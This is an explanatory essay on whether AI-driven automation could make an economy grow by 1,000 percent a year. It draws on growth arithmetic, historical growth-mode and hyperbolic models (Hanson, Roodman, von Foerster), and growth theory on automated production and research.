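# Could an economy grow by 1,000 percent a year, and how seriously should such scenarios be taken?

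## What growth of 1,000 percent a year would mean

An economy growing by 1,000 percent a year would produce eleven times as much each year as it did the year before (the original output plus an increase of ten times that amount). Economists usually measure growth by real gross domestic product (real GDP), the value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year, corrected for price changes. "Final" means that the flour in a loaf of bread counts once, in the price of the loaf. Gross world product (GWP), the sum of all countries' GDP, has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. Some economists and AI researchers think that machines able to do most human work could make it grow much faster, and a few have spoken of economies that double several times within a year. Growth of 1,000 percent a year is one of these most extreme scenarios.

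Growth of 1,000 percent a year would multiply GDP by eleven every year. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) describes gross world product in two equivalent ways, as the number of people times their average income or as everything the world makes, with each item weighted by its value. Output can therefore double because people make twice as many things or because they make things worth twice as much, so an elevenfold rise in GDP need not mean eleven times as much steel. Economists have doubts about the measure itself at such extremes. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Anton Korinek asks "growth in what?", since GDP is measured from a human point of view, and Phil Trammell of Stanford told Epoch AI, a research group, that real GDP "is not a quantity". *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) offers a workable convention, defining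 output as the figure a statistical agency would report if it worked at least as well as the best ones do now and properly accounted for new products.

### The arithmetic

Large percentages are a poor guide to the speed of growth. Better measures are the doubling time and the continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 1,000 percent a year, output multiplies by 11 each year, so the continuous growth rate is ln 11 = 2.40 per year. Output then doubles every ln 2 / 2.40 = 0.289 years, or 3.5 months.

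| Growth per year | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time | Size after one year (start = 1) | Size after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | 23.4 years | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| 15% | 0.14 | 5.0 years | 1.15 | 2.01 |
| 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years | 1.30 | 3.71 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year | 2 | 32 |
| 1,000% | 2.40 | 3.5 months | 11 | 161,051 |
| 409,500% (monthly doubling) | 8.32 | 1 month | 4,096 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ |

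An economy that grows by 1,000 percent in a year becomes eleven times larger. The same increase would take 81 years at 3 percent a year and about nine years at 30 percent. As an annual rate, 1,000 percent is 333 times 3 percent, but it is 81 times as high when both are expressed as continuously compounded rates.

Davidson tries to make 30 percent growth imaginable by speeding up history. The electrification of Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the pace, it would have taken seven years, and at 81 times the pace, about ten months. At 81 times the pace, the mobile phone would have gone from the first commercial handset in 1983 to the some 3.5 billion smartphone users of 2021 in less than half a year. The scaling is crude, since technical change and measured output need not grow at the same rate, but it conveys how much designing, building, selling and learning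 would have to happen within a few months for measured growth to be that high.

Another approach, which the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas recommend in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), is to ask how much richer people will be in 15 years and then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. (Moll and Imas write "ten times as rich" as "1,000%", which is a level, not a growth rate of 1,000 percent a year.) An economy that grew by 1,000 percent a year would reach ten times its size in eleven and a half months. After 15 years it would be about four quadrillion times as large, a figure that is hard to treat as a forecast.

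Even growth of 30 percent a year has strange results. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's work, assumed that incomes double every 2.5 years and calculated that people would be about 1,000 times richer after 25 years. The average American income is now roughly 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation, so 25 years of such growth would have to multiply incomes by ten times as much as all of human history has so far. Jones found this very hard to imagine. At 1,000 percent a year, the same thousandfold rise would take less than three years.

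### Why the debate is about 30 percent

The 30 percent threshold is arbitrary. It is ten times the current growth rate of about 3 percent, and it is used largely because of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a long report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson defined "explosive growth" as GWP growth above 30 percent a year and asked whether it might happen by 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had already used growth of 20 to 30 percent as the mark of "transformative" AI.

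The factor of ten was somewhat plausible given past growth. In the data Davidson used, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so the next tenfold increase would bring it to 30 percent. Tamay Besiroglu gave much the same reason in the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, saying that the Industrial Revolution brought roughly a tenfold acceleration.

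Jones thinks the row proves very little. The ratio depends on how slow ancient growth is assumed to have been. For long periods it may have been close to zero, in which case growth has already accelerated almost infinitely and the same reasoning could justify any number. In Jones's view, the robust lesson of history is that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson conceded that the ratio is sensitive to the starting point but kept some faith in it, arguing that an economist in 1600 who reasoned as Jones does would have wrongly ruled out growth of 3 percent. To guard against arbitrarily low starting points, Davidson proposed counting only growth rates that societies kept up for several doublings in a row.

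The reply gives a fair reason not to dismiss 30 percent growth for being strange, but it gives much less support to 1,000 percent. By Davidson's count, 30 percent is one tenfold step above today's growth rate, and 1,000 percent is about two and a half. By Jones's, reaching 1,000 percent would take a jump more than 300 times as large as any on record.

Later writers kept the threshold but defined it more precisely. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when a year's GWP exceeds 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing GWP with its earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut an economy to one eleventh of its size and it recovered within a year, it would have grown by 1,000 percent but be no larger than before the disaster. Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders used the same test in a bet, reproduced in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, with a deadline of January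 2043 and an alternative condition on the world's energy use.

Most of the published debate concerns growth at or below this line. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent in total to American GDP over ten years, with others who think growth of more than 30 percent a year is plausible. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) turned five published visions of the future into growth paths, of which the fastest ran at 30 percent a year and the next at 18. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, labelled a scenario in which growth reaches 15 percent by 2030 "extreme". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent. Moll and Imas regard 4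 to 5 percent as a sensible baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and consider even that a massive change.

Anyone who wants a verdict on 1,000 percent growth from this literature therefore has to derive one. A year in which output rose to eleven times its earlier peak would also count as explosive growth, since output would have risen by more than 30 percent. The probability a person gives to explosive growth by some date is therefore the highest they can consistently give to 1,000 percent growth by that date. It doesn't set a matching lower bound, because an argument for 30 percent growth may not support even 40 percent.

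### Those who have spoken of more

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, describes AI systems that first automate AI research and then, once they far exceed human ability, turn to robotics, factories and the rest of science. Aschenbrenner writes that growth could then reach 30 percent a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year." Two doublings in a year amount to growth of 300 percent, three to 700 percent and four to 1,500 percent, so growth of 1,000 percent requires about three and a half. The most natural reading of Aschenbrenner's phrase falls a little short of that, though it could also include four doublings.

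Aschenbrenner qualified the remark. Regulation might keep lawyers and doctors human, people might prefer human nannies, and society might resist the spread of robot factories, all of which would hold down overall GDP growth. Explosive growth would come wherever people had removed such barriers, perhaps first in military production. He also reprinted the economist Robin Hanson's table of past growth modes (long periods in which output grows at a roughly constant rate) and added a row for superintelligence, with question marks for the doubling time.

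Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the other much-quoted statement in 2026, advising people to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s." Elon Musk endorsed it. Moll and Imas, who quote the advice, take it to mean growth of 100 percent a year. Douglas may have meant that, but the statement doesn't specify how often the economy would double. Three doublings over the decade would need only 23 percent a year. A remark of his in Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic研究员：2030年代，普通人或比今天的富豪过得更好* suggests slower growth, at least in the first years. Douglas said that if investment in computing keeps growing fast, AI's productive capacity could amount to a second world GDP by the early 2030s. That would be one doubling in six years, or about 12 percent a year.

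Musk had gone further in December 2025, writing that "triple-digit is possible in ~5 years" in a post that the news site ForkLog reprinted. Triple-digit growth means 100 to 999 percent, so even the boldest of these public statements mostly fall short of 1,000 percent, and none includes a calculation supporting a particular rate. They are evidence of what some well-placed people consider thinkable, but they are little help in choosing between 100 and 1,000 percent.

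### One year, many years, one industry

The effect of 1,000 percent growth depends largely on how long it lasts. A single year at that rate, followed by a return to 3 percent, would raise output as much as 81 years of growth at 3 percent. An enormous one-time jump like this might follow if a great deal of work became automatic at once. Five such years in a row would multiply output about 161,000 times. That would require something that keeps reproducing itself every few months, at a scale that soon dwarfs everything that exists today.

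The bets on fast growth mostly concern the first kind. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, which Moll and four others agreed to in August 2026, the fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person rises by 15 percent above its earlier peak in any one year through 2033.

Yearly totals also understate the growth rate during a short burst. Suppose output is flat, then grows at the 1,000 percent rate from 1 January to 31 December, and then is flat again at eleven times the old level. Because most of the rise comes late in the year, total output for that year is only 10/2.40 = 4.2 times the year before, so the statistics would record growth of 317 percent, followed by 164 percent the next year. For one yearly total to be eleven times the last, the growth would have to continue for about two years or be faster still.

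A single firm or industry can grow at rates that a whole economy has never approached. Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for 2025 at nearly $4.6 billion, up about twelvefold in a year. That is growth of more than 1,000 percent. It is also a few thousandths of one percent of world output, and revenue overstates what a firm adds to GDP, because it includes the cost of everything the firm buys from others. (Anthropic's operating loss that year was over $8 billion.)

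If only a tenth of the economy grew, that tenth would have to become 101 times larger, with its products still valued at the old prices, for the whole economy to become eleven times larger. But prices usually change in such cases. Jones points out that the number of calculations a given sum buys has risen by more than 30 percent a year for decades, and that farming, once about half of GDP, became so productive that it shrank to a couple of percent. In both cases the product became cheap and its share of GDP fell. Davidson's definition allows industries to grow at different rates, so fundamental physics, for example, might advance no faster than today. But at 1,000 percent growth, very little of the economy by value can lag behind.

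### Possible, probable, important

Moll and Imas write that "absolutely nothing" in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and that the economy could in theory double every year at some point in the 2030s. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

Whether an economy could grow by 1,000 percent a year depends on how fast machines could build more machines and what would run short, which are questions for growth theory, engineering and physics. How probable such growth is also depends on whether people would build those machines, allow them to run and want what they make, and on how far ahead one looks. Moll and Imas explicitly leave aside what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, whereas Davidson asks about the period up to the end of the century.

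The question of how much this possibility should count in decisions prompted Davidson's research. Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money and effort to devote to the risks of advanced AI, and the case for that work is stronger the larger AI's effects are and the sooner they come. An institution in that position may have good reason to study an outcome it considers improbable. How far the outcome should change its plans depends on the stakes, the cost of preparation, and whether anyone can tell a probability of one in a hundred from one in a million.

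## What the long history of world output suggests

World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, but for most of the past ten thousand years it grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Researchers have fitted curves to this long record and extended them to estimate how much faster output might grow. Some treat history as a few long eras of steady growth, each far faster than the one before, while others treat it as one continuous acceleration, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Both kinds of curve can reach growth of 1,000 percent a year within this century.

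### Growth in steps

Robin Hanson made the most detailed case for separate eras in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), which models world output over two million years. Nobody measured output for nearly all of that time, so Hanson began with a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred output from population estimates. When most people live near subsistence, output is roughly the number of people times a bare minimum income, and De Long adjusted that income according to how fast the population was growing. For dates before 10,000 BCE, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. His series had 54 points.

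He then looked for a few exponential terms, each with a constant doubling time, that would together reproduce the series. The simplest model adds them up. A slow term dominates at first, while a faster one starts tiny and eventually overtakes it. Four terms fitted with an average error of 1.8 percent, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning and seemed only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. So Hanson tried a more flexible way of combining an old term *x* with a new term *y*:

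(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/a)

With *a* = 1 this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the switch from old to new more abrupt, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. Hanson preferred this version, which needed only three terms and had an average error of 1.7 percent with the same number of adjustable parameters.

| Model | Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Times faster than the mode before |
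|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three terms (preferred) | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | about 150 |
| | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 |
| | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 |
| Four terms, added | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | about 150 |
| | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | about 270 |
| | (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 |
| | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 |

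The speed-up for hunting compares the growth of human output with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. Industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years in the preferred model, although world output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explained the gap by saying that the world was still in the middle of a long, slow transition and that growth would speed up further.

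### If the next step resembled earlier ones

To extrapolate, Hanson assumed that each new mode speeds up growth by a factor drawn from the same distribution. In the preferred model, dividing 6.3 years by the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Growth of 1,000 percent a year is much slower, with a doubling time of 3.5 months. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow roughly 7 million-fold in a year, and one that doubled every 1.3 weeks would grow about a trillion-fold.

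The four-term model gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. At 0.05 years, output would grow a millionfold each year, and at 0.1 years a thousandfold. Doubling in one year is growth of 100 percent, and doubling in four years is 19 percent a year, which is too slow to count as explosive. None of the seven estimates is close to the 0.29 years that 1,000 percent growth requires, with five implying much faster growth and two much slower.

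The date of the next transition is even harder to estimate. If the industrial mode multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, the preferred model puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both already past when Hanson revised the paper. Other ways of counting gave 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. Hanson illustrated such a transition with one that begins to affect growth noticeably in 2041, and in which output by 2047 has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before.

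The forecast also changed between versions. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message Hanson posted online in June 1998, gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the abstract of another version of the paper, he wrote only that history "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days. Later, in *Testing My Growth Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote of an economy doubling every month or faster. That pace would exceed 1,000 percent a year, but most of the 1998 range would not. Estimates that run from days to years give little help in choosing a number.

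Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-term model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and in his series it grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it dated industry's dominance to 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed, from 6.3 years to 6.4, and Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

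This is a fair test of whether an era already under way will continue. It doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the Industrial Revolution from the record of hunting and farming, because by 1900 the revolution was more than a century old. A forecaster who had tried, dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups, would have predicted doubling times of about six and four years. Those are close to Hanson's fitted 6.3 years, but the world economy has never grown that fast. At 3 percent a year, it takes 23 years to double.

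The small sample is a more basic difficulty. Hanson called his preferred model's estimate remarkably precise because its three results lie within a week of one another. But even if every speed-up comes from one distribution, a fourth draw has an even chance of falling outside the range of the first three. One of the three also depends on animal brains. Hanson answers readers who find the numbers too fantastic much as Davidson answered Jones, by saying that similar predictions would have seemed equally fantastic before farming or industry. That reply gives no reason to prefer an estimate of two weeks to one of two years.

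Hanson's account of how new modes begin offers another check. He supposes that a new mode starts as a small part of the old economy, already growing at its own fast rate, and raises overall growth only once it has become large. Most fast-growing activities never get that large, because the size of the rest of the economy limits them. He suggests scientific journals as a possible forerunner of industry. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. If the pattern holds, something should already be growing at the speed of the next mode. Hanson's candidate is computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years, and he mentions formal models of machine intelligence that reach similar or higher speeds. An economy that grew as fast as the hardware would expand by 41 to 100 percent a year, which is explosive growth but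 far below 1,000 percent.

### Growth that rises with size

The rival reading does not divide history into eras. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* that fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population, as Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

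The idea behind the curve is that the growth rate depends on the size of the thing that is growing. If *y* is population or output, then

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*ᴮ

where *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly size affects growth. With *B* = 0 the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. With any *B* above zero, growth speeds up as *y* rises, and *y* reaches infinity at a finite date *T*. At any earlier time *t*, the growth rate is

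1 / (*B* × (*T* − *t*))

so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. Von Foerster's value of *B* was very close to 1, which makes the doubling time about half the time left. By Shendruk's account, his formula had world population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave an influential explanation of why size should matter for growth. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at the same time. As long as incomes stay near subsistence, better techniques feed more people, who then have more ideas. Kremer fitted a model of this kind to population estimates going back a million years.

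David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the same approach to output in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He added chance events whose effects carry forward, so that an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel, and everything that followed, by a thousand years. He fitted the model to gross world product since 10,000 BCE and found *B* = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then simulated thousands of possible futures from 2019 onward. Output reached infinity by 2047 in half of them, and the chance of it never doing so in the model was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

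A simple example in Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy shows where the acceleration comes from. Suppose an economy doubles its labour, capital, skills and technology in one generation. Doubling the first three would double output, and doubling technology would double it again, so output quadruples. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input triples and output rises ninefold.

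Under the formula with *B* = 0.55, growth passes 30 percent a year about seven years before the date when output becomes infinite, and it passes 1,000 percent, a continuous rate of 2.40, about nine months before. By the time growth reaches 1,000 percent, output on the smooth curve in Roodman's essay would be some 700 times its 2019 level. A hyperbolic economy would grow at about that rate only briefly, because growth would keep accelerating and reach absurd rates within months.

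### What the infinity means

No economy can become infinite, and Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model is being used outside the range in which it works. Innovations spread instantly in the model but take time to spread in reality. People change how much they invest when their circumstances change. The flow of energy from the sun and from inside the earth also limits what an economy on earth can do. When Roodman added natural resources that shrink as the economy uses them, simulated output took off and then collapsed.

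A curve can describe ten thousand years of growth well and fail in the next fifty, so the impossible endpoint doesn't refute the acceleration that leads up to it. But the endpoint also doesn't show how far along the curve an economy could get. That depends on what makes growth leave the curve, and at what growth rate this happens. Roodman thinks the infinities point to instability, which could lead to some kind of economic explosion or to a collapse.

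World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, according to Roodman's essay, and has since fallen by half. The total stayed close to von Foerster's formula until the 1990s, Shendruk writes, but the acceleration had stopped long before that. People had begun to have fewer children as they grew richer, which was not a limit most people worried about in 1960.

The end of hyperbolic population growth wouldn't have surprised von Foerster. *Time* reported when the paper came out that he didn't really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that he expected society to find some way to limit its numbers. Population is the only hyperbolic trend whose end anyone has seen, and it broke when growth was about 2 percent a year. Output need not follow population, but the example shows that such a trend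 can end long before it nears any physical limit.

### Guesswork about the ancient world

Both readings depend on figures for times when almost nobody collected statistics. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined several archaeological datasets that economists had not used before, and found that hyperbolic growth fit the best of them slightly worse than rival models did. In his view, growth clearly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and it could equally have been a single jump.

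Hanson's series has similar weaknesses. Roodman checked the source of the estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BCE and found an apparent arithmetic error. The area and population density given in the source multiply to 9.65 million. That is more than twice the number of people usually assumed for 10,000 BCE, so with the corrected figure the hunting era would show no steady growth. The estimate of 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BCE comes from genetic evidence about the group from which modern humans descend, which may have been only part of the population then alive.

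De Long's figures also include an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000 as a rough allowance for better and more varied goods. This may be why output in Hanson's series grew 37-fold in the twentieth century, whereas growth of 3 percent a year would have made it 19-fold.

Roodman tested how much such errors matter. He lowered and then raised all the output figures, changing the oldest by a factor of about 2.7 and the newest hardly at all. The median date of infinity moved only from 2047 to 2050 or 2043. Switching to De Long's figures made a larger difference, moving the date from 2031 to 2022 when both series stopped in 2000. These tests answer the worry that ancient output was uniformly higher or lower than people think. They don't settle Garfinkel's doubt about whether growth was speeding up at all between the beginnings of farming and 1500, because errors that differ from one date to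 the next could create such a trend or hide it.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as hyperbolic. Garfinkel examined the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means *B* = 1. Roodman's estimate is about half that, but any value above zero still implies infinite output in a finite time. Evidence against strict proportionality therefore doesn't rule out a weaker acceleration.

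Replying to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too poor to use. An error of 50 percent in the population of 1 CE would be enough to erase the apparent speed-up. But he thought that discarding them favoured neither side. Growth did accelerate after 1500, when the data are better, and a model with three separate eras fits that period badly despite having more parameters. This argument has some force against Hanson's clean exponentials but less against Garfinkel, since a single change spread over several centuries would also look like acceleration while it lasted.

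Hanson looked to archaeology for support. If the move from hunting to farming was as smooth as the later move to industry, growth should have risen gradually from about 100,000 years ago, without a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. In *Testing My Growth Model* he cites stone-pointed spears made 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with features of much later villages. Such finds suggest gradual change, but a model of continuous acceleration would predict it just as well. They also conflict somewhat with his earlier paper, in which the transition to farming was sharper than the transition to industry.

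### The steady century

The evidence from recent times is much better, and it shows no acceleration. By Roodman's figures, American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy puts growth per person in the leading economies at about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of an increase and perhaps a recent slowdown. Poorer countries have grown faster by catching up with richer ones, but they can't keep growing faster in this way once the gap has closed.

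Both readings fit this record poorly. The figures in Hanson's table imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019 in the preferred model and 2.4-fold in the four-term one, but it only doubled. On Roodman's smooth curve, output rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, which would take average growth of 11 percent a year. His own checks also show a poor fit. The Industrial Revolution was faster than his model would have predicted from earlier data, with output in 1820 higher than in about 95 percent of simulated histories. Since 1960, actual output has fallen steadily lower within the model's predicted range.

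Roodman replies that steady growth is the harder thing to explain. Standard economic models produce it by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. If larger output instead leads to more research, more capital and more people, growth tends to speed up or die away. The steadiness is also odd because American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising at about the same pace. He notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but leaves open whether the current one will.

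How much weight the decades since 1960 deserve depends partly on whether history is measured in years or in doublings of output. They make up about half a percent of the years since 10,000 BCE, but output doubled slightly more than three times in them, out of fewer than sixteen doublings in all. If growth depends on the size of the economy, doublings are the natural unit, and the slowdown is a substantial part of the record. AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, found it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation. It added that machines able to replace human labour could change the part of the slowdown that comes from falling birth rates.

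The slowdown is strong evidence against treating 2047 as a forecast and against the idea that growth automatically speeds up as the economy gets larger. It is much weaker evidence against another step up in growth of the kind Hanson describes. Farming economies grew slowly for thousands of years before industry, so we would expect a long steady period in the middle of an era whether or not a faster era follows.

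### The size of another step

Even Garfinkel, who rejects the hyperbolic curve, is confident that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution. The simplest extrapolation is therefore to suppose that this one change happens again. The result depends heavily on which doubling times one takes for farming and for industry:

| Farming doubling time | Industrial doubling time | Speed-up | Doubling time after an equal speed-up | Growth per year |
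|---|---|---|---|---|
| 909 years | 6.3 years (Hanson's preferred model) | 144-fold | 2.3 weeks | about 7 million-fold |
| 860 years | 15 years (Hanson's four-term model) | 57-fold | 3.1 months | about 1,300% |
| 909 years | 23.4 years (growth of 3% a year) | 39-fold | 7.2 months | about 220% |

The second row comes close to 1,000 percent only because it combines the last two terms of Hanson's four-term model into one change, which he did not do. The third row is based on the world's actual growth since 1900, and its result is about a fifth as large. Benjamin Jones counts the Industrial Revolution as a rise in growth of about three percentage points, and another rise of that size would bring growth to only 6 percent.

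The record gives no reason to prefer multiplying over adding, or one row of the table over another. Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point in *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes. He considers Hanson's projection a reasonable best guess if growth modes follow a regular pattern, but he sees no very strong reason to expect a pattern in their timing or in the growth they bring. He still thinks the past gives reason to consider another explosion plausible, whether growth accelerated continuously or in steps.

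The growth rate of world output has changed by a large factor at least once, and probably more than once, so a century of steady growth is too short a record to rule out 1,000 percent a year. But the long record doesn't show whether future growth is more likely to be 6, 100 or 1,000 percent. Narrowing that range requires asking what would cause the next change in growth and what would limit it.

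## What growth theory allows and what holds growth back

Economists usually explain steady growth by pointing out that machines need people to run them. A firm can buy more machines out of last year's output, but it can't increase the number of people that way, and a second lathe adds little if only one person is there to run it. Extra capital therefore adds less and less output. Growth eventually settles at the rate at which technology makes workers more productive, which has been about 2 percent a year in rich countries. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review how economists' models behave once machines can replace those workers.

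### Machines that build machines

The simplest case is full automation, a state in which machines can do every task that production needs. Output then depends only on capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers. Suppose that each unit of capital produces *A* units of output a year, that people save a share *s* of output and turn it into new capital, and that a share *d* of the existing capital wears out each year. The growth rate is then

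*g* = *sA* − *d*

Trammell and Korinek describe *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Capital in rich economies is worth about three years of output, so *A* is now near 0.33. About 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If *A* stayed the same and people saved everything, the continuous growth rate would be 0.28, which compounds to 32 percent a year. If they saved a quarter of output, the rate would be 0.03, roughly the current growth rate of the world economy. Full automation therefore doesn't bring fast growth by itself, but it removes the diminishing returns to capital, so a rise in *A* or the saving rate *s* speeds up growth permanently rather than for a few years.

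The formula also gives the *A* that any growth rate requires, and with it the time a machine has to earn back its own cost:

| Share of output saved | *A* for 30% a year | Time to earn back cost | *A* for 1,000% a year | Time to earn back cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.31 | 38 months | 2.4 | 4.9 months |
| 50% | 0.62 | 19 months | 4.9 | 2.5 months |
| 25% | 1.25 | 9.6 months | 9.8 | 1.2 months |

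At any given saving rate, growth of 1,000 percent a year requires capital about eight times as productive as growth of 30 percent does. If half of output is saved, *A*, the productivity of capital, has to be almost fifteen times its current level for 1,000 percent growth. Production data are needed to tell whether any real machinery comes close to that.

How far automation would raise *A* depends partly on what it costs to replace a worker. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which AI systems and people are interchangeable, technology stands still, and labour of both kinds earns 70 percent of income. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain costs about $15,000, not counting a robot body. At that price, growth could exceed 30 percent a year if people saved a fifth of output. They stress how uncertain the price is. With a higher estimate of the brain's computing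 power, the price would be $150,000, and explosive growth would look unlikely until hardware became cheaper.

In the same equations, growth of 1,000 percent requires AI workers that cost about $770 each. Computing hardware halves in price roughly every two and a half years, so the price could fall from $15,000 to that level in about eleven years. But the equations reach this growth rate only because, in them, vast numbers of cheap AI workers get $40 of output a year from every dollar of ordinary buildings and equipment, about a hundred times as much as people get today. That is much harder to believe than the fall in computing prices, because a car factory with a hundred times as many engineers would not make a hundred times as many cars.

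### Automated research

A fifteenfold rise in *A* would have to come mostly from better technology, and AI might speed up research as well as production. Growth economists often describe technical progress with an equation of this kind:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*R* is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 if new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. In the long run, technology grows by λ/β percent for each 1 percent growth in research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated this ratio at about one third for the American economy, so research effort has to grow by about 3 percent for technology to grow by 1 percent.

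If machines did all the research while people still did the production, output would rise in step with *A*, and so would the money available for machine researchers. Growth would then speed up without limit only if λ/β were above 1. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if the ratio is one third, automated research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, perhaps after a burst of faster progress. Some fields seem to have a higher ratio than the average. In semiconductors, efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce, which suggests a ratio near 5 if the industry owed nothing to research elsewhere. The ratio for AI software also seems to be above 1.

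Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) apply this reasoning to AI research. In their approach, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, *A* measures how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and the amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by *A*. With a fixed amount of computing power, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because each gain in efficiency adds more research labour than the next gain requires. In their model, better hardware can also increase the number of AI researchers, which creates a second feedback loop. However, the condition that λ is greater than β concerns AI systems, not GDP. AI could rapidly become more efficient without making an economy grow by 1,000 percent if farms, factories and hospitals couldn't make use of it as fast.

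Once machines do the production as well as the research, acceleration becomes much easier. Suppose that output is proportional to *A* × *K*ᵇ, where *K* is capital and *b* = 1 means that twice the capital yields twice the output. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if

*b* + λ/β > 1

since every rise in output then pays for more capital and more research together. With Bloom's estimate for the whole economy, any *b* above 0.68 is enough. This is probably the best theoretical argument for explosive growth, because it works even if ideas are as hard to find as they have been in recent decades.

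In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two forms of such acceleration. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity on a particular date, as it does on the hyperbolic curve that Roodman fitted to history. Type I follows if machines do all the production while technology improves at a steady pace, and the acceleration can be slow. If *A* starts at 0.33 and half of output is saved, growth would take about 135 years to reach 1,000 percent with technology improving by 2 percent a year, 28 years at 10 percent and 10 years at 30 percent.

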